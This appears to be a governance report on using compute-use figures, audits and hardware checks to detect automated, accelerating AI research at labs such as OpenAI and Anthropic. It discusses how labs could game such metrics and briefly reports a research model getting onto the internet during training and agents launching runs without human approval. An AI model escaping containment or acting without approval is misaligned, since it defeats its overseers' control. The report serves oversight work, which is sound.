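Knowing about events inside a lab can change how much a surge tells us about whether research is accelerating. In the month after a pause, for example, compute use will almost certainly rise either way. If the chance of a rise is 95% whether or not research is accelerating, then seeing one leaves the probability of acceleration unchanged at 10%.

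### When the figure becomes a target

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down, and Anthropic has proposed using compute figures to enforce an agreement to do so. A lab that faced consequences for a high figure would have a reason to lower it, and it might find an easier way to do that than slowing its research. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

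A lab could lower its ratio of internal to external inference without doing less research or reporting anything false. Suppose a rule capped the ratio at 0.40. In the second quarter, the invented lab's ratio is 18 ÷ 40, or 0.45. The lab could give customers another 5 units of free use, which would bring the ratio down to 18 ÷ 45, or 0.40. It could instead move 2 units of research to an outside contractor that buys tokens as a customer, which would bring the ratio down to 16 ÷ 42, or 0.38.

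Incentives can also inflate the figures. A lab that wants investors to believe it is automating research has a reason to report heavy use of agents. If managers judged researchers by their token use, some researchers would leave agents running on pointless tasks.

In the Bayesian example, this behaviour would make a jump in the ratio less common in accelerating quarters and more common in others. If the ratio jumped in only 40% of accelerating quarters and in 20% of others, a jump would raise the probability of acceleration to just 18%. The ratio would then be weaker evidence than the raw surge was before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. Past data would not reveal the problem, because it comes from a time when labs had no reason to change their behaviour.

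Using several figures helps, because a lab would have to shift all of them at once. For example, giving customers free tokens lowers the ratio but leaves internal GPU-hours unchanged. Collecting some figures only for information, with no limits attached, would also help.

### Which second signals help most?

The best second signal is one that the common false alarms don't affect. Compute efficiency fits fairly well, because neither running a model on mathematics problems nor restarting after a pause improves it. Chan and colleagues define it as the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, so a lab that needs half as much as it did a year ago has made a twofold improvement.

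An acceleration could have an effect large enough to see within months. If efficiency normally triples each year, it improves 1.3-fold each quarter. If research on algorithms went 2.5 times as fast, efficiency would double each quarter.

In the Bayesian example, suppose efficiency rises above its trend in 60% of quarters when research is accelerating and in 10% of other quarters, independently of the ratio. After a jump in the ratio, an above-trend rise in efficiency would raise the probability of acceleration from 44% to 82%. If efficiency stayed on trend, the probability would instead fall to 26%.

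Measuring efficiency is the hard part, because a proper estimate may require training models that the lab would not otherwise need, though Chan and colleagues think the lab could save money by concentrating on post-training. The measure also doesn't capture the best performance a lab can achieve. The compute needed to score 50% on a test might keep falling while the highest score stayed at 75%. Gains in efficiency can also come from better data or larger training runs as well as from automated research.

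How researchers spend their time is better evidence of automation than compute use. Chan and colleagues propose software that classifies what is on a researcher's screen. If people spent less time writing code and designing experiments and more time directing agents and checking their work, this would be strong evidence that AI was taking over the research. New chips or a mathematics project would hardly change how most researchers spend their day. But the software would miss thinking done on a walk, a change in company priorities could also shift people's time, and many researchers would object to the surveillance. Even perfect records would show only that AI was doing more of the work, not that research was progressing faster.

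The amount of code researchers produce is easier to collect, but it exaggerates their gain in productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. That estimate is a lower bound, but it is well below the eightfold increase in code.

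Scores from unreleased models come closest to measuring progress itself. They still need compute figures to explain them, as Todd's attempt to interpret Mythos Preview in spring 2026 shows. On Anthropic's own index, the model seemed to represent about six months of progress in two. Todd considered four explanations:

- a fluke, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals
- an unusually large increase in training compute
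- general skills that help with many tasks at once
- much more productive researchers

He found the first two the most plausible. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested a much larger model. He also doubted that researchers had sped up enough. Greenblatt estimated a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity, which would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. METR, which had seen Anthropic's internal data, later ruled out faster growth in training compute.

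Scores also stop being useful when models reach the top of a test. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already done so on all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

This table shows what one would expect to see in each case:

| Case | Compute use | Efficiency | Researchers' time | Internal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Up | On trend | Little change | On trend until a larger model arrives |
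| Mathematics project | Internal inference up | On trend | Little change | On trend |
| Restart after a pause | Up from a low base | On trend or behind | Back to normal | On trend or behind |
| Automation without acceleration | Up | On trend | More spent on agents | On trend |
| Automation with acceleration | Usually up | Above trend | More spent on agents | Above trend |
| Last human bottleneck removed | Little change | Above trend | Less spent on planning | Above trend |

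Efficiency and internal scores distinguish accelerations from the other cases, but they change only after the faster research has produced results. Compute use and researchers' time can change earlier, so the most useful combination is an early measure to prompt a closer look and a later one to confirm the acceleration.

### How far ahead of a release?

Chan and colleagues warn that by the time lagging metrics show a worrying trend, there may be much less time to intervene. How much time remains depends on which development one wants to act before.

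At OpenAI, researchers' use of agents climbed steeply from late July 2026, probably because they had gained access to Astra. By August 7 the company was slowing the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was still setting out the safeguards for a future release, so the climb began at least five weeks before the public got the model. That is not much time, because if OpenAI had published monthly figures with a one-month delay, the figure for August, the first full month of the climb, would have come out at the end of September.

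Faster research at a lab affects the next model more than the one its staff are already using. The next major model OpenAI released after Astra was GPT-6.2 Astra. EconoTimes reported its risk ratings on November 18, almost four months after the climb began. Monthly figures would have given about seven weeks' warning of that model, and quarterly figures with the same delay would have given less than three weeks'. How much Astra contributed to its successor is not public, so these numbers show only how the timing could work.

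Delaying a release lengthens the warning because the model comes out later, though outsiders don't learn of the faster research any earlier. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards, and the company says that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases in general.

Some dangers arise before a model is released, so the release date is the wrong point from which to measure how much warning there was. The research model that got onto the internet in September did so during training. Compute figures published a month later would have been too late to warn anyone, even if they came out long before the model's public release.

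## Who can see how a lab uses its compute?

Only the lab can see both how busy its chips are and what they are doing. Other people see less, or see it later, or have to keep quiet about it. This table lists the main candidates for collecting compute figures, with rough delays:

| Collector | Can see | Cannot see | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab | Every job, who started it and which chips it used | The purpose of a job that nobody labelled | Minutes to days |
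| Cloud providers | Chip-hours, power and network traffic | What the work is for | Hours to a month |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal data and staff, within an agreed scope | Anything outside the scope | About three months from METR's arrival at Anthropic to its public report |
| Employees | Their own team's work and tools | Often the company-wide totals | None, but they owe the lab confidentiality |
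| Governments | Whatever they can legally demand | Whatever they don't think to ask for | Weeks or months |
| Outside analysts | Power capacity, spending and construction | How the lab divides its compute | Seven weeks to nine months |

### The lab's own records

A lab's job scheduler, the software that assigns work to chips, records who started each job, how many chips it used and for how long. Billing records link that chip time to a team, and agent logs list the commands each agent gave. To measure how much compute AI directs, a lab has to combine these records. If an agent starts a training run from a researcher's account, the scheduler may attribute the chip time to the researcher, and only the agent's log would show that no person approved the run.

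Compute use is harder to account for when staff and customers share the same chips. The lab has to divide the chip time between them, perhaps by counting tokens, which gives only a rough estimate.

Some customers also use a lab's models on chips the lab doesn't control. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this could take up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's whole fleet. If OpenAI uses half its fleet to serve customers, counting Microsoft's use too would lower OpenAI's ratio of internal to external inference by up to a third. Anthropic pays for the compute when cloud companies sell access to Claude, so its accounts already include that use. Anyone comparing the two labs' ratios would have to correct for this difference.

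### Cloud providers

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added SpaceX and CoreWeave in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A regulator could therefore learn about most of the world's AI compute from these five companies.

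Heim, Fist and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that cloud providers should act as intermediaries for AI regulation by keeping records, verifying what customers do and helping to enforce rules. They pointed out that providers largely already have the non-confidential data needed to work out how much compute a job used and whether it was large-scale training or inference.

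Being able to tell training from inference would have been enough to find a very large training run, but it isn't enough to find automated research. An agent testing ideas for the next model and an agent working for a customer both look like inference. Reinforcement learning also makes training and inference harder to tell apart. Network traffic might help a little, because customers' requests come from outside the data centre and internal agents' requests may not, but a lab can route both through the same servers.

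A provider's bills may not show how heavily a lab uses its chips either. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, and it may pay about the same whether the chips are busy or idle. Power use would be a better guide, because idle chips draw less.

Each provider also sees only the part of a lab's compute that it supplies. If Anthropic moved its research agents from Amazon's chips to Google's, Amazon would see a drop and Google would see a surge, even though Anthropic's total use had not changed. A regulator would need data from every provider to distinguish such a move from a real increase.

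Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly run on chips their parent companies own, so there is no independent provider to ask about their compute use. Some providers also compete with their customers. Google and SpaceX both rent chips to Anthropic while developing rival models, and Anthropic would have good reason to object if either studied its workloads closely.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside testing used to mean getting access to a model and testing what it can do, which doesn't show how many copies of it are working inside the lab. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and the tests of GPT-5 covered long autonomous tasks, deception and hacking. METR has even assessed models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Qwen, without the companies' involvement, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It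 could not have learned about the companies' internal compute that way.

METR's access to internal information grew during 2026. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies provided their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used AI internally and how fast it was progressing. In both cases METR depended on the companies to provide the right information.

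An evaluator who works inside a lab can look for a surge in compute use. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR staff "employee-like access". Six of them have company equipment and workspace in its offices and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic's no-veto testers signal a shift in AI oversight*, but it can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

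Compute figures are an obvious candidate for redaction. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists "compute or training information" as an example of information the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. The company wants evaluators to see such information and publish their reasoned conclusions instead of the information itself. METR's staff might see internal inference triple but be able to say only that research appeared to be speeding up. That warning would still be valuable, but readers would have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing the figures.

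In its assessment of Anthropic, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could do more damage to an early warning than a redaction. Monthly compute figures might have given seven weeks' notice of GPT-6.2 Astra, and a six-week delay would have used up most of it.

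These terms came after some dispute over who controls publication. *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what their evaluators publish.

Evaluators' independence is also a matter of degree. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on labs for access.

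Access alone doesn't produce a series of figures. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter. For compute, a repeatable test could be as simple as running the same query on the scheduler's records every month. Fifteen interviews and a one-off data review are far better than such a query for explaining an acceleration, but they are a slow way to detect one.

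### Employees

Researchers may be the first to notice a surge. They know when a new model arrives, how many agents they are running and how long their experiments wait in the queue. The people who allocate chips between teams know more, because they see demand across the whole research organisation. Any of them could tell the public the same day if their confidentiality agreements did not prevent it.

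Researchers can also put pressure on a lab without disclosing anything themselves. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers at OpenAI and other companies who challenge executives, shape policy and speak their minds online. A lab that needs these people might publish its compute figures if they asked.

A dispute at OpenAI suggests that sharing information can be risky. In October 2026, AP reported that the company had fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR.

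If employees think they could lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator, evaluators will learn less from interviews. Data that evaluators can look up themselves would then matter more.

### Governments

A government could ask a lab for its internal breakdown of compute use and keep the answer confidential, which would remove the main commercial objection. Regulators have already begun asking questions. Linford reports that in October 2026, demands from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, ran to more than 50 pages, and the European Union opened its first inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic under its AI Act. Since August, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, but officials can learn no more about a lab's compute from testing its model than anyone else can.

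The main weakness is that officials get answers only to the questions they ask. A request for total compute or the size of the largest training run would miss internal inference. A one-off request also produces only a snapshot, like Anthropic's figures for a week in July, but detecting a surge requires repeated measurements over time.

Some useful information comes out through legal proceedings. The $50 billion figure for OpenAI's 2026 compute spending comes from testimony by its president, Greg Brockman. Labs have also voluntarily promised some openness. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

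### What OpenAI, Google and Meta have published

Labs other than Anthropic publish very little about how they use AI to build AI. When a report on the subject came out in October 2026, Perrigo (2026) called it "a rare look" in the Time article *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*.

OpenAI has published the most about its compute use. It is the only frontier lab to have disclosed its total capacity over several years, in gigawatts of electrical power, and it has released several data series on its researchers' use of agents. OpenAI published its usage data on September 6, and by October 5 Epoch AI had fitted trend lines that allow for sudden changes in growth. They show researchers' spending on coding agents, at API prices, recently doubling about once a month. The surge became public knowledge within weeks because OpenAI chose to publish the data. But OpenAI has disclosed only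 the growth in the share of research compute that goes to internal coding inference, not the share itself.

Google has given one broad figure. Its finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2025 and slightly more than half in 2026. The cloud share and the remainder both include Google DeepMind's work, because the cloud business covers most corporate use of its Gemini models. It is unclear whether Google measured the split in dollars, power or computing capacity.

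Google's parent company, Alphabet, reports a cost called "Alphabet-level activities", which consists mostly of shared AI research and development. This cost averaged $4.2 billion a quarter in 2025 ($16.8 billion for the year) and rose to $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The increase of nearly 30% might reflect more compute, but the category also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy.

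Meta has published even less that would help. It said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, including the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, later promised the company's AI lab "by far the greatest compute per researcher", but outsiders don't know how many people Meta counts as researchers or whether he was counting compute for final training runs.

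### Estimating a lab's compute from outside

Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, the most thorough public attempt to fill these gaps, estimates how much compute five developers have. It came out in September 2026 with figures for the end of 2025, a delay of about nine months.

The estimate for OpenAI starts from the 1.9 gigawatts the company disclosed and proceeds in four steps:

1. Allow for rounding and for other errors in the figure.
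2. Allow a 10% chance that it covers whole data centres, including cooling, in which case the computing equipment gets less power.
3. Assume that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling, after a delay of half a quarter to two quarters for installation.
4. Divide the power by what each type of chip needs, and convert the result to H100-equivalents.

How much computing power a given amount of electricity can supply depends heavily on the mix of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's power after the first two steps is 1.95 gigawatts, which would supply 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100 and 2.4 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI's estimate for the actual mix is 1.74 million.

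The other developers require more guesswork:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.7 | What the power figure covers, and the chip mix |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 2.5 | Its share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 2.0 | A power figure that comes from a rival |
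| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.7 | Its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.3 | How much of its newest site was running |

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has the narrowest interval. Most of its chips are at two sites near Memphis, and SpaceX described both in the filing for its stock-market listing. Epoch AI could also follow the construction of the second site with satellite images.

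The estimate for Anthropic depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, many of which are Amazon's and Google's own designs. The memo could also be wrong.

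It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's compute their AI labs use. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 3.4 million H100-equivalents in operation and that DeepMind used 46% of them, but it considers anything from 32% to 67% plausible. It calls its similar estimate for Meta "vibe-sy".

These figures all measure the capacity available to a developer. Epoch AI does not model how much of the time the chips are in use, so the figures would not change if a lab put idle chips to work on research.

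### What spending data add

Spending offers an independent check on estimates based on power. Epoch AI used OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and typical rental prices to estimate 1.64 million H100-equivalents for the end of the year, very close to the 1.74 million above. The same method gives 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third more than the power-based estimate of 384,000.

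Spending data can also arrive sooner. On November 18, seven weeks after the third quarter of 2026 ended, Epoch AI published Anthropic's spending for that quarter, which was nearly $10 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Anthropic's spending at about $3 billion in the first quarter, with $6 billion planned for the second. On these figures, spending more than tripled between the first quarter and the third.

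But much of the rise may come from a single contract. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. The full rate is $3.75 billion a quarter, more than half of the $7 billion increase. The contract shows that Anthropic wanted a lot more chips quickly, but not whether it wanted them for customers or research.

Converting dollars into chips introduces another large error. At $2 per hour for each H100-equivalent, $10 billion pays for 2.3 million of them for a quarter, but at $3 it pays for only 1.5 million. Anthropic may be paying even more for SpaceX's chips. If the contract covered only the 280,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1, the price would be about $6 an hour for each. The contract also covers chips at Colossus 2, so the actual price is lower by an unknown amount.

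Securities filings can be more informative than a total because they separate research costs from the cost of serving customers. SpaceX's filing shows that infrastructure and cloud costs at its AI business rose in 2025 by $1.44 billion under research and development and by $412 million under cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering its products. This comes close to a split between research compute and external inference, though the business also includes the social network X.

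Suppliers' filings also contain clues. Nvidia told investors that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI is almost sure that this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words.

Epoch AI has enough data to break down the spending of only three companies: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. For Anthropic, it can separate research compute from other compute, but it can't separate staff costs from other spending. This makes it hard for outsiders to calculate how research spending is shifting from wages to compute.

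### Why totals cannot reveal internal inference

Even the best accounts group compute for research agents with training and experiments. OpenAI's spending shows how much this can hide. In 2024, the $5 billion of research compute that Denain and Wu broke down was nearly three-quarters of a reported total of $6.8 billion. In 2025, research took about $8 billion of $16.3 billion, or about half.

Spending on research compute therefore rose 1.6-fold while all other compute spending rose 4.6-fold, so research's share of the total fell. But internal inference could have grown tenfold within the research budget without changing either number, as long as OpenAI ran fewer experiments or smaller training runs to make room for it.

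Suppose that half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 went to research and that an invented 5% of this half ran internal agents. The agents would have used about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If their use then tripled, they would need another 87,000, or 5% of the company's total. Epoch AI's interval for the total is more than ten times as wide as this increase. Even an exact total would not help much to detect the increase, because OpenAI added that much compute every three and a half weeks on average in 2025.

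Analysts could try to estimate external inference from a lab's revenue and subtract it from the lab's total compute. Even if they knew that OpenAI used exactly 870,000 H100-equivalents for customers, the uncertainty in the total would still leave research compute anywhere from 380,000 to 1.32 million. They would then have to subtract training and experiments, about which they know even less.

Outside estimates can show roughly how fast a lab's total compute is growing, even if its estimated level is wrong. If OpenAI's power figures include cooling, for instance, the estimates for 2024 and 2025 are both too high by a similar factor, so the growth rate between them is still about right. That rate is one of the trends against which to judge a surge, but the figure for internal inference has to come from someone with access to the lab's records.

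## How could a lab's own figures be checked?

Most of these figures would be hard to verify because labs would collect them. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate their automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that independent organisations corroborate the figures or collect the data in a standard way. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor the measurements it published in September, including compute allocation. METR's October assessment did not check the compute allocation.

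In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published two articles on verified compute allocation disclosures, a general procedure in which labs would regularly publish how they divide their compute and an independent auditor would check the figures. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says the auditor would need to confirm that the lab uses its visible compute as it claims and that it has no other compute. A week later, Dean and Larsen set out the steps, though they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

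### What the log records

Dean and Larsen want to verify a slowdown in which labs move compute away from research that makes AI more capable. They roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

The lab starts by logging every workload with its type of chip, its GPU-hours and the period in which it ran. The other entries depend on the kind of work:

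| Workload | User | Other information |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code, datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents it started |
| Internal inference | Account key | Model, tokens, transcript, and any research jobs launched |
| External inference | Customer's account | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the workload being monitored |

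Next, the lab converts all its chips to a common unit such as the H100-equivalent. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative log, one training job used 96,000 GB200-hours, or 240,000 H100-hours at 2.5 H100s per GB200. The choice of ratio can change research's measured share of compute. If a lab uses 100 GB200-hours for research and 250 H100-hours for customers, research gets half the compute at a ratio of 2.5, but 55% at a ratio of 3. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their ratios, so readers could at least notice if a ratio changed.

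AI systems and people then sort the workloads by whether they improve capabilities. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. The lab also estimates its idle compute, such as spare chips and new racks not yet in use.

Finally, the lab publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, and a third-party auditor verifies them. The report would include an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the lab says do not improve capabilities. The lab would choose these at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a wrongly classified project used a tenth of the compute for all projects in this category, 30 independent draws would include it 96% of the time.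 If it used a fiftieth, they would include it only 45% of the time, or 70% over two reports.

In Dean and Larsen's example of a lab that is not slowing down, 66% of compute goes to improving capabilities, including 2% that serves customers but also feeds into training. Another 19% only serves customers, 4% goes to other research, 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, and 7% is idle.

### Turning the log into a warning

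A report in this form would not show the surge at the invented lab. All compute not used to serve customers would probably count as capabilities work, and that share rose only from 70% to 73% while internal inference more than tripled.

Giving internal inference its own line would help, but Dean and Larsen define it broadly, to include evaluations and the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning as well as coding agents. If those attempts take up half of the invented lab's post-training, internal inference in this sense goes from 17.5 units to 34, which is less than double. The figures need a separate line for research agents to serve as a warning.

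The log already records which agent started each research job, so a lab could easily calculate the share of experiment compute that AI launches. To calculate the share that AI directs, the lab would also have to record whether a person approved each job.

Counting experiments also requires a rule for restarts. If a run crashes twice and an agent restarts it each time, the log may list three jobs for one experiment. Agents that restart more failed jobs would then raise the count without testing more ideas. A lab could avoid this by giving every restart the same experiment number as the original run.

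Reports every two weeks would be frequent enough for a warning, as long as the audit did not delay them. A rough figure is enough to start asking questions about a surge, although penalising a lab for exceeding a cap requires an accurate one. Labs could publish their figures at once and correct them after the audit, as statistics offices do with economic growth. Lifland considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than verification. Disclosure matters more for a warning, because a warning that only the auditor sees doesn't help outsiders.

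### Three hard cases

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer some rules for sorting workloads. They think that wrongly excluding work that speeds up AI progress is worse than wrongly including work that does not, and that activities using very little compute hardly matter. They exclude some narrowly defined safety research and product development, but say the definition could be easier to apply without these exclusions. The simplest definition would count everything a lab does.

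Suppose an agent repairs software that assigns both customers' requests and research jobs to chips. A lab that included every doubtful case would count all the agent's compute as capabilities work. A lab could instead split the compute according to how many chips each side uses, which would assign 73% to research in the invented lab's second quarter. Either method is fine for a warning if the lab uses it consistently, because a constant share of repair work hardly affects growth.

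A rule that ignores small uses of compute is riskier, because it could have left out the start of OpenAI's 100-fold surge in internal coding inference.

The second case is safety research that also improves capabilities. For example, Anthropic's agents studied how a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and a good answer might help a lab train more capable models as well as safer ones. Dean and Larsen count any work with both effects as capabilities work. The overlap also matters in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. Among the rules Gan tested that keep these shares constant, committing to one before the safety technology is known has little downside unless safety work also advances capabilities.

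For a warning, whether AI or people do the work matters much more than what the work is for. Agents that can do safety research by themselves could probably do other AI research too, so their compute should count toward the total. A lab could tag each job twice, once for its purpose and once for whether AI led it. Anthropic's shares for July overlapped, which already allowed for this.

In the third case, customers' contracts forbid the lab from keeping their prompts or the model's answers, an arrangement called zero data retention. Dean and Larsen's log would still record the account, the model, the tokens and the GPU-hours, but not the transcript. An auditor could confirm that the account belonged to an outside customer who had paid for that many tokens, and so count the work as external inference, but could not find out what the customer was doing.

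Dean and Larsen allow the same exemption for internal inference, where it would do more harm. Without transcripts, an auditor could not easily tell an agent improving a training method from one drafting contracts for the legal department.

### How large could the error be?

Dean and Larsen judge that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if a lab is under strong pressure to misreport. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. They derived that figure by reasoning about what the measures could achieve, not from a trial inside a lab.

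An error of 6% would be small enough for checking a large slowdown. In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities work falls from 66% of compute to 20%, a drop nearly eight times as large as the error. Internal inference is a much smaller share of compute, so the same error matters more. If the error means 6% of all compute, it equals 9 units in the invented lab's second quarter, half of its internal inference. Counting those 9 units in the wrong category would make 3.6-fold growth look like 1.8-fold growth, slightly below the lab's usual doubling.

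A consistent error distorts the growth figure far less. A lab that always missed half of its internal inference would still report 3.6-fold growth. Auditors looking for a surge should therefore focus mainly on changes in how a lab labels its work.

### Comparing the log with other records

Some checks do not rely on the lab's labels. An auditor can add up the log and compare the total with the chips in the lab's contracts and cloud bills. The invented lab logged 750 million H100-hours in the second quarter. If its contracts covered 370,000 H100-equivalents, those chips could have supplied about 810 million hours, and the 7% gap would be a plausible amount of idle time. If its contracts covered 400,000, the gap would be 14%, or about 25 units, more than all of the lab's internal inference.

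Electricity bills could help show whether such a gap was idle time. Outside estimates of a lab's chips, such as Epoch AI's, are too rough for this.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more automatic version, in which secure hardware issues a receipt for each workload. An operator could then show that the FLOP on its receipts add up to the capacity of its data centres. But if jobs reach only 15% to 35% of a chip's peak speed, the receipts would leave at least 65% of the theoretical capacity unexplained, so chip-hours would be easier to reconcile.

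None of these comparisons can find mislabelled compute, because moving 9 units from one category to another leaves the total unchanged.

### Automatic tagging

Someone has to look at the jobs to find wrong labels. Chan and colleagues suggest using one classifier to tag the jobs that people and agents submit to a cluster, and another to tag agent and chat logs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a stricter option, in which people could use the chips only through a limited interface. The interface could require certain information about every job, which would make automatic checks much simpler.

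A classifier's mistakes would tend to make a surge look smaller. Suppose a classifier mislabeled 5% of the invented lab's internal inference as external, and 5% of its external inference as internal. Internal inference would then appear to rise from 6.25 units to 19.1, or 3.1-fold instead of 3.6-fold. Customers use much more inference than staff, so mislabeling a small share of customer use as internal inflates the low starting figure.

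Auditors could check the tags on a random sample. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for catching providers that do not run a model as promised, shows how small a sample can be. If a fraction α of requests is bad and a test catches a fraction d of the bad ones, the number of requests needed to keep the chance of missing the problem down to η is

N = log η ÷ log(1 − α × d)

With α = 10%, d = 1% and η = 5%, N is about 3,000, however many billions of requests the provider handles.

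Estimating a share takes a similar amount of work. To measure a share of 12% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to sample about 4,000 GPU-hours at random. The hard part is classifying each one correctly.

### Physical evidence

An auditor who does not trust the lab's software can measure the chips directly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the readings chips give about themselves can reliably reveal the training of language models if the operator is honest. To avoid relying on the operator's honesty, the study used a probe that would belong to the auditor. The probe was attached to the power supply of a single GPU and recorded 1,610 traces of its electric current, covering 17 open models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. In 680 of the traces, the operator was trying to deceive the auditor.

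*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies the idea to checking an operator's declared workloads, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. Both experiments are very small compared with a frontier lab's hundreds of thousands of chips.

Measuring the power use of a whole data centre would be simpler, but the results can mislead. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three rules for recognising training, and all three misclassified five other kinds of load as training. Power use that follows the pattern of training therefore doesn't prove that anyone is training a model.

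*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) looks for signs inside the chip that could distinguish training from inference. Numerical precision is a poor guide, since developers sometimes train large models at low precision too. A more promising sign is whether the model's weights, its internal numbers, change in memory, because training updates them repeatedly. The report expected this check to be feasible within three years. But even a perfect test for training could not distinguish internal from external inference.

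*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum post about agreements between rival states, argues that checking only how compute is split between training and inference would not prevent covert AI development. The figures used for a warning can be less accurate than those used for such an agreement, but they must break compute use down further than training and inference.

### Proving which model ran

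Cryptographic methods can provide evidence about individual outputs. *DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check a model's tokens against those of a trusted copy that uses the same random seed, allowing for the small numerical differences that occur even in honest runs. Within 300 tokens, the check can detect almost perfectly whether a provider has cut costs by storing each of the model's weights in 4 bits.

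*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers models with up to 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The operator commits to a record of the whole calculation before learning which parts it must prove. This ties the result to a particular set of weights but not to a product name, so someone still has to check that the model the lab sells under that name uses those weights.

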